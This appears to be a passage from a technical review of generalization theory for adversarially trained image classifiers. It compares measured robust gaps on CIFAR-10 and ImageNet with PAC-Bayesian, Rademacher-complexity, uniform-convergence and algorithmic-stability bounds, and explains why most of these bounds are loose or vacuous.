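A robust gap of 59% is not typical of current training methods. Xiao and colleagues mention work from 2020 and 2021 that reached about 80% robust accuracy in training and 60% in testing. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a 10-step PGD attack to measure the gaps of eight training methods, including its own. ImageNet is a set of 1.28 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

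| Data | Network | Attack radius | Robust gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 8/255 | 1.21% to 4.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual network | 8/255 | 2.86% to 10.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide residual network | 8/255 | 3.12% to 15.67% |
| ImageNet | Wide residual network | 4/255 | 8.72% to 19.72% |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 8/255 | 9.79% to 17.56% |

The first row has the same architecture, dataset and attack radius as the VGG-16 networks with gaps of 58% to 70%. The number of training images, the depth, the width, the pixel range and ε are all unchanged, so C_adv is too. C_adv therefore cannot explain why the gap in the first row is more than twelve times smaller.

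Most of the difference lies in the training error. The wide residual networks correctly classified 56% to 62% of attacked CIFAR-10 test images. Adding the gaps to these figures gives a robust training accuracy of only 64% to 68%, compared with almost 100% for VGG-19 in the earlier experiments. Robust test accuracy differs much less. The VGG-19 network of Xiao and colleagues correctly classified 41% of the test images under PGD, and the VGG-16 networks of Luo and colleagues correctly classified 44% to 47% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks.

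The training schedule probably explains much of this. Luo and colleagues stopped 20 passes after the first cut in the learning rate, while the earlier experiments continued for 100 passes after it, which left far more time for robust overfitting. Random changes to the training images, such as flips and crops, do not seem essential, since a deeper version of the wide residual network trained without them had gaps between 3.03% and 11.27%.

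For networks like these, the margin γ can't be set to the 5th percentile of the attacked training margins, because that percentile is positive only if the network withstands the attack on at least 95% of its training images. If the network withstands it on 65%, any positive γ must lie above the 35th percentile, so the guarantee on the robust error is more than 35% even before the complexity term is added. A smaller measured gap therefore doesn't lead to a better guarantee, even if the norms fall.

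### Bounds below 1 for randomized networks

Guarantees below 1 exist for networks under attack, but they apply to a different kind of classifier, one that uses randomness. The classifier in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) draws new weights for each prediction from a normal distribution Q around the trained values. It then adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and outputs the most frequent answer, a method called randomized smoothing.

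Smoothing gives an upper bound on the true robust training error without a search for the worst perturbation. If the winning class receives at least a share p > ½ of the noisy copies, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the prediction, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The bound counts a training image as an error if the prediction is wrong or if this certified radius is below the attack radius.

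The PAC-Bayesian theorem then bounds the robust error on new data. Let q be the certified training error and Q_0 a prior distribution over the weights, fixed without looking at the examples that enter the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error is at most the largest p that satisfies

KL(q, p) ≤ [ KL(Q‖Q_0) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and KL(q, p) is this divergence for two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. With q = 0.40, n = 50,000, δ = 0.01 and KL(Q‖Q_0) of about 490, the right-hand side is 0.01 and the bound is 0.47. Sampling the weights and the noise adds small corrections.

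The bound replaces the norm product with the squared distance between the trained weights and the centre of the prior, divided by the variance of the random weights. Mustafa and colleagues suggest that the weight noise smooths the expected loss as a function of the weights, so the bound doesn't need a worst-case estimate of the network's steepness.

They obtained bounds below 1 for a network with 4.8 million parameters on MNIST and a VGG-like network with 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10. Both bounds were only slightly above the certified error on held-out test images. The difference between the bound and the certified training error was about the same for both networks, even though one was much larger. They were surprised that adversarial training lowered the certified training error without widening this difference much.

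The CIFAR-10 result depends heavily on the prior, which had to be learned from data. With a prior chosen in advance, the trained network did no better than random guessing. Training and certifying one CIFAR-10 network took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported adversarial bounds below 1 for majority votes over many classifiers. Their bounds cover an averaged form of the adversarial error, in which the perturbations are partly random. Mustafa and colleagues object that these bounds give no guarantee against the worst perturbation.

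The 2024 bounds cover the worst perturbation, but only for ℓ2 attacks, so they are hard to compare with the VGG gaps. The ℓ∞ attack allows an ℓ2 change of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, a value used in one of the CIFAR-10 experiments, an image can be certified against a change that large only if the winning class receives at least 99.975% of the noisy copies.

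## Why a bound can be tight for a class and loose for a trained network

For the VGG networks, the upper bound on the robust gap is far above 1, as is the lower bound on score complexity when measured in margins, although no gap can exceed 1. Both bounds can be correct because the lower bound applies to the scores of a whole class of networks, not to the gap in one network's errors.

Apart from the training error and the confidence term, the guarantee exceeds 1 only because it is computed from scores instead of losses. For losses between 0 and 1, the complexity is at most ½, and reaching ½ requires a loss of 1 on every example with a positive random sign and 0 on the rest. A guarantee computed from the losses would therefore be at most 1 plus the training error and the confidence term. The contraction inequality instead multiplies the complexity of the scores by 1/γ, even though the ramp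 loss stops changing once the margin is above γ or below 0. Working with losses would probably not make the guarantee useful, because the norm limits allow a class so large that it can probably fit almost any labels.

The choice of data explains little of a bound's looseness for a trained network, because the lower bound from single ReLU units holds for every dataset, including photographs. The choice may matter more for the width factors, whose lower bounds use examples placed on separate axes or in separate caps.

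The supremum over networks matters much more. That lower bound relies on single-unit networks, whose weight matrices all have rank one, and training from random weights is unlikely to find them. If a trained matrix stretches 512 directions equally, its Frobenius norm is √512 times its spectral norm. Over 16 such layers, the product of Frobenius norms is 512⁸, or about 5 × 10²¹, times the product of spectral norms, which is the most the layers could stretch an input. Real layers stretch less evenly, but the difference between the two norms is still the main reason the PAC-Bayesian bound for VGG-19 was smaller.

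### Two layers whose strongest directions do not meet

Spectral norms can also overstate the stretch, because their product assumes that each layer's strongest output direction is the next layer's strongest input direction. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = ρ(10x₁ + 0.05x₂), h₂ = ρ(10x₁ − 0.05x₂), f = 10h₁ − 10h₂.

The first layer stretches inputs most along x₁, which affects both hidden units equally. The second layer responds most strongly when the two units' values move in opposite directions. Each matrix has a spectral norm of about 14.1, so the norm product is 200. But when both units are active, the x₁ terms cancel and f = x₂. If x₁ is well above ε, an ℓ2 attack of size ε therefore changes the output by at most ε, while the norm-product bound is 200ε.

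Changing the output to 10h₁ + 10h₂ leaves every norm the same and gives f = 200x₁. Any class defined by these norms contains both networks, and its complexity reflects the second one. Rescaling the hidden units doesn't help, since the incoming and outgoing weights are already balanced.

The error compounds with depth. If the norms overstate the stretch of each pair of layers by a factor of 10, they overstate the stretch of a 16-layer network by a factor of at least 10⁸. Replacing the norm product with the true steepness would not easily fix this, because the bound would then need the width factor found earlier for orthogonal inputs.

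### Uniform convergence over trained classifiers only

Keeping only the functions that training produces does not always remove these causes. In the linear example of Nagarajan and Kolter, each input has a signal part 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and a noise part with D normal coordinates of variance 32/D. Training takes one gradient step from zero weights, which gives w = Σ y_i x_i.

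The signal adds 4 to the score of every example. The noise adds about 32 to the score of a training example, because w contains that example's own noise vector. On a new example, the noise contribution has mean zero and, with D = 256n, a standard deviation of 2. The classifier therefore makes no training errors and has a test error of about 2.3%.

Reversing the noise in every training example, while keeping the signals and labels, changes the scores to 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed dataset is as typical as the original because the noise distribution is symmetric. Uniform convergence requires each classifier's error on every typical dataset to be close to its error on new data. We may exclude a small share of datasets as atypical, but we must exclude the same datasets for all classifiers, and each classifier has its own reversed dataset. The bound is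 therefore at least about 0.977.

The same trick gives the Rademacher complexity of this class of trained classifiers. For any pattern of random signs, we can reverse the noise only in the examples with positive signs and train on the result. The classifier is then wrong on exactly those examples when their original noise is restored. The complexity of the 0–1 losses is therefore about ½, the largest possible value, so the generalization theorem gives a vacuous guarantee. The usual norm bound is also vacuous. The weights have norm 6√n, the inputs have norm 5.7 and the training margin is 36, so the bound is about 1.9 for every n.

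The failure also appears in a trained network. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, using n training examples, with n ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000. The test error fell roughly as 1/√n. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points.

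More data can make norm-based bounds worse. For five-layer networks trained on MNIST with a batch size of one, the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to the number of training examples, n. The test error fell as n^(−0.43), while two standard bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. The problem was less severe with larger batches. The VGG sample sizes in the previous section assume that norms stay fixed as n grows, so they may be too small.

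### How far the result reaches

The example doesn't rule out one-sided bounds, because every classifier in the restricted class has a test error of at most about 2.3%. Its test error therefore cannot exceed its training error by more than that. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but argue that existing techniques, including PAC-Bayesian ones, are effectively two-sided.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability in classification and still fail to explain how one algorithm generalizes on one distribution. Learnability is a much stronger requirement because it demands success on every distribution. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* adds that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay, which is common in adversarial training.

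Nagarajan and Kolter consider only unattacked data, but their linear example can be adapted to the robust gap. An attack has no effect on a classifier with zero weights, so one full-batch step of adversarial training from zero gives the same w as a step of ordinary training. If n = 50,000 and the signal part is lengthened to 0.339, the signal contributes 5,760 to every score. An ℓ2 attack of radius 0.3375 then lowers every score by 5,744.

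| Example | Original signal | Longer signal, no attack | Longer signal, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 36 | 5,792 | 48 |
| New example | 4 | 5,760 | 16 |
| Training example with reversed noise | −28 | 5,728 | −16 |

With the longer signal and no attack, the classifier classifies all three kinds of example correctly, and uniform convergence holds. Under attack, its robust error is almost zero on both training and new data, but it misclassifies the entire reversed dataset. The two-sided bound on the robust gap is then close to 1, although the true gap is close to 0.

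The attack radius is about 6% of the input norm, similar to the ratio in the CIFAR-10 attack. However, the example works only if the attack cancels between about 99.4% and 100% of the signal's contribution to the score. The example proves that an attack can make uniform convergence fail, but it gives little reason to think this happens on photographs. Repeating the two-sphere experiment with adversarial training would be a more informative test.

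### Measuring weights from their initial values

A less drastic way to narrow the class is to limit how far the weights move during training. A wide network starts with large random weight matrices, and training may change each unit only slightly. The measure that Lei and Xie use for networks with one hidden layer, described earlier in words, is a path norm. With one output it is

κ = Σ_j |v_j| · ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖₂,

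where w_j⁰ and w_j are the initial and trained weights of unit j, and v_j is its output weight. This is never larger than the product R_W R_V, where R_W limits the Frobenius norm of the change in the hidden weights and R_V that of the output weights. It can be much smaller. If all h output weights equal 1/√h and only one unit moves, κ is smaller than the product by a factor of √h.

Their lower bound for ReLU networks holds for every dataset:

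Rad_S(F) ≥ R_V (R_W − r₀) ‖X‖_F / (4√2 n) + R_V A / (2√2 n).

Here r₀ is the norm of the smallest initial weight vector among the hidden units, and A is the square root of the sum of the squared initial hidden outputs on the sample. The first term comes from networks that use only one unit and replace its initial weights completely. The second comes from networks that keep the initial hidden weights and change only the output layer. The upper bound has the same two kinds of term but can contain an extra factor of order √(log h), so the two bounds don't quite match up to a constant. The lower bound also requires R_W ≥ r₀, so it doesn't apply when training moves the weights very little.

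The experiments used two binary tasks, separating the digits 1 and 7 in 13,007 MNIST images and airplanes from automobiles in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The hidden layer had from 64 to 262,144 units on MNIST and up to 131,072 on CIFAR-10. The largest network had about 2.7 × 10⁸ weights, roughly 20,000 for each training image. Lei and Xie scaled every input to length 1 and stopped training when the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. They repeated each run with five random seeds. With all constants included, theirs was the only bound in the comparison that stayed below 1 in every setting.

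So a bound with a nearly matching lower bound can still give a guarantee below 1 if the quantity it depends on stays small in trained networks. But these tasks are easy, and early stopping helps keep the weights near their initial values. The experiments also vary the width rather than n. In Nagarajan and Kolter's five-layer networks, the distance from initialization grew at least as fast as n^0.4. A bound proportional to that distance divided by √n would fall by at most about 20% with ten times as much data.

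### Algorithmic stability

Stability analysis studies the training algorithm rather than the class. An algorithm is s-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes its expected loss at any point by at most s. The expected gap between training and test loss is then also at most s. If we swap a training example for a new one and retrain, the new example takes the old one's role, so the expected gap equals the expected change in loss caused by the swap.

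We can compare two runs of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on datasets of n examples that differ in one example. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small, a step on a shared example cannot move the two sets of weights farther apart. They can move farther apart only when SGD picks the differing example, which happens with probability 1/n at each step. After T steps of size α, the weights differ on average by at most 2LαT/n, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights.

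An attack removes this protection because the worst-case loss has kinks. For one weight w, take the loss −ywx + ε|w| with ε = 0.1 and step size α = 0.1. Two runs at w = 0.001 and w = −0.001 each take a gradient step on the same example. Apart from a shift common to both, the step moves them to −0.009 and 0.009, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018. This increase doesn't depend on n.

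*On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) applies bounds for general nonsmooth losses to this problem. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that the kinks shrink with the attack radius. It shows that one step adds at most αη to the distance between the weights, where η = 2L_z ε and L_z measures how fast the loss gradient changes with the input. The table gives the orders of the bounds on this distance for convex losses. The lower bounds hold for some loss and some pair of datasets.

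| Setting | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, smooth loss | LαT/n | Not considered |
| Xing and colleagues | Lα√T + LαT/n | α√T + αT/n, for T ≥ n |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2022 | ηαT + LαT/n | ηα√T + LαT/n |

Xiao and colleagues' upper bound reduces to the standard one at ε = 0, which is why they present it as an improvement. The older upper bound also applies, and it is smaller once T exceeds about (L/η)². The extra term can therefore grow at most in proportion to T at first, and at most as √T after that.

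The lower bounds concern the distance between weights, and two distant sets of weights can have the same loss, so these bounds don't prove that the robust gap is large. Lower bounds on score complexity have a similar limitation. The upper bounds are also worst-case bounds, because uniform stability does not depend on the data distribution, as *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) notes.

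### Whether stability bounds track measured gaps

Xiao and colleagues trained networks with a fixed learning rate and attack radii from 2/255 to 10/255. During robust overfitting, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii, as their bound suggests. The fall was roughly linear in T for small radii and closer to √T for large ones, which they do not explain. Combining the two upper bounds gives the same pattern, because the change from T to √T comes 25 times later at 2/255 than at 10/255. This match is only suggestive, because the theory assumes convex losses.

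The bound of Xiao and colleagues fits the timing less well. It grows with the sum of the step sizes, so with the learning-rate schedule of the VGG experiments, about 95% of its growth comes in the first 100 passes. Robust test accuracy starts to fall only around the 100th pass, when the steps become much smaller.

The values are also too large to be useful. With L = L_z = 1, ε = 8/255, a learning rate of 0.01 and 200 passes in batches of 128, the attack term in the newer bound on the gap is about 49. The older bound gives about 3, ignoring constants. The standard term is 0.03.

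Tian and Mao (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* that the attack terms also do not vanish as n grows. If the weights stay bounded, the true generalization gap of a fixed network goes to zero by uniform convergence, so the attack terms must be loose for large enough n. Tian and Mao's own bound can fall as 1/n if the attack changes smoothly with the weights. But for nonconvex losses, the bound contains a sum that is at least 2^T after T steps, which exceeds 10³⁰ when T = 100. For the usual PGD attack, which uses only the signs of the gradient, the bound converges to a constant as n grows. Replacing the sign function with a smooth approximation reduced the measured gaps, but it also weakened the attack.

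*Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) changes the algorithm to remove the attack term. The new algorithm keeps a second set of weights u, adds a penalty (p/2)‖w − u‖² to the training loss, and alternates between training w with SGD and moving u towards w. With a large enough p, the penalty makes the problem for w strongly convex, so one example can change its solution by only order 1/n. If SGD solves that problem accurately enough and the loss is not too far from convex, the bound on the gap becomes order T^q/n with q < 1.

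In a toy test with the loss ‖w − z‖₁ and ten-dimensional normally distributed data, they report that the gap of ordinary SGD does not converge to zero as n rises to 100,000. The gap defined in this report, however, must converge to zero if the weights stay bounded. If every weight is between −1 and 1, the expected worst gap is at most 20/√n, which is about 0.06 for 100,000 samples.

On image data, the new algorithm largely stopped robust test accuracy from falling late in training. TRADES is a training loss that penalizes changes in the network's output under attack. The robust test accuracies below are for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

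| Training data | Loss | SGD | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 50.80% | 51.66% |
| With extra unlabeled images | Adversarial | 58.41% | 59.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 51.91% | 55.23% |
| With extra unlabeled images | TRADES | 59.45% | 62.76% |

Removing the attack term from the bound gained about 1 to 3 percentage points, while adding the extra images gained 7 to 8. Averaging the weights along the training path, a common technique without such a guarantee, gave robust accuracy similar to the new algorithm's. So the guarantee may not be what improves the results.
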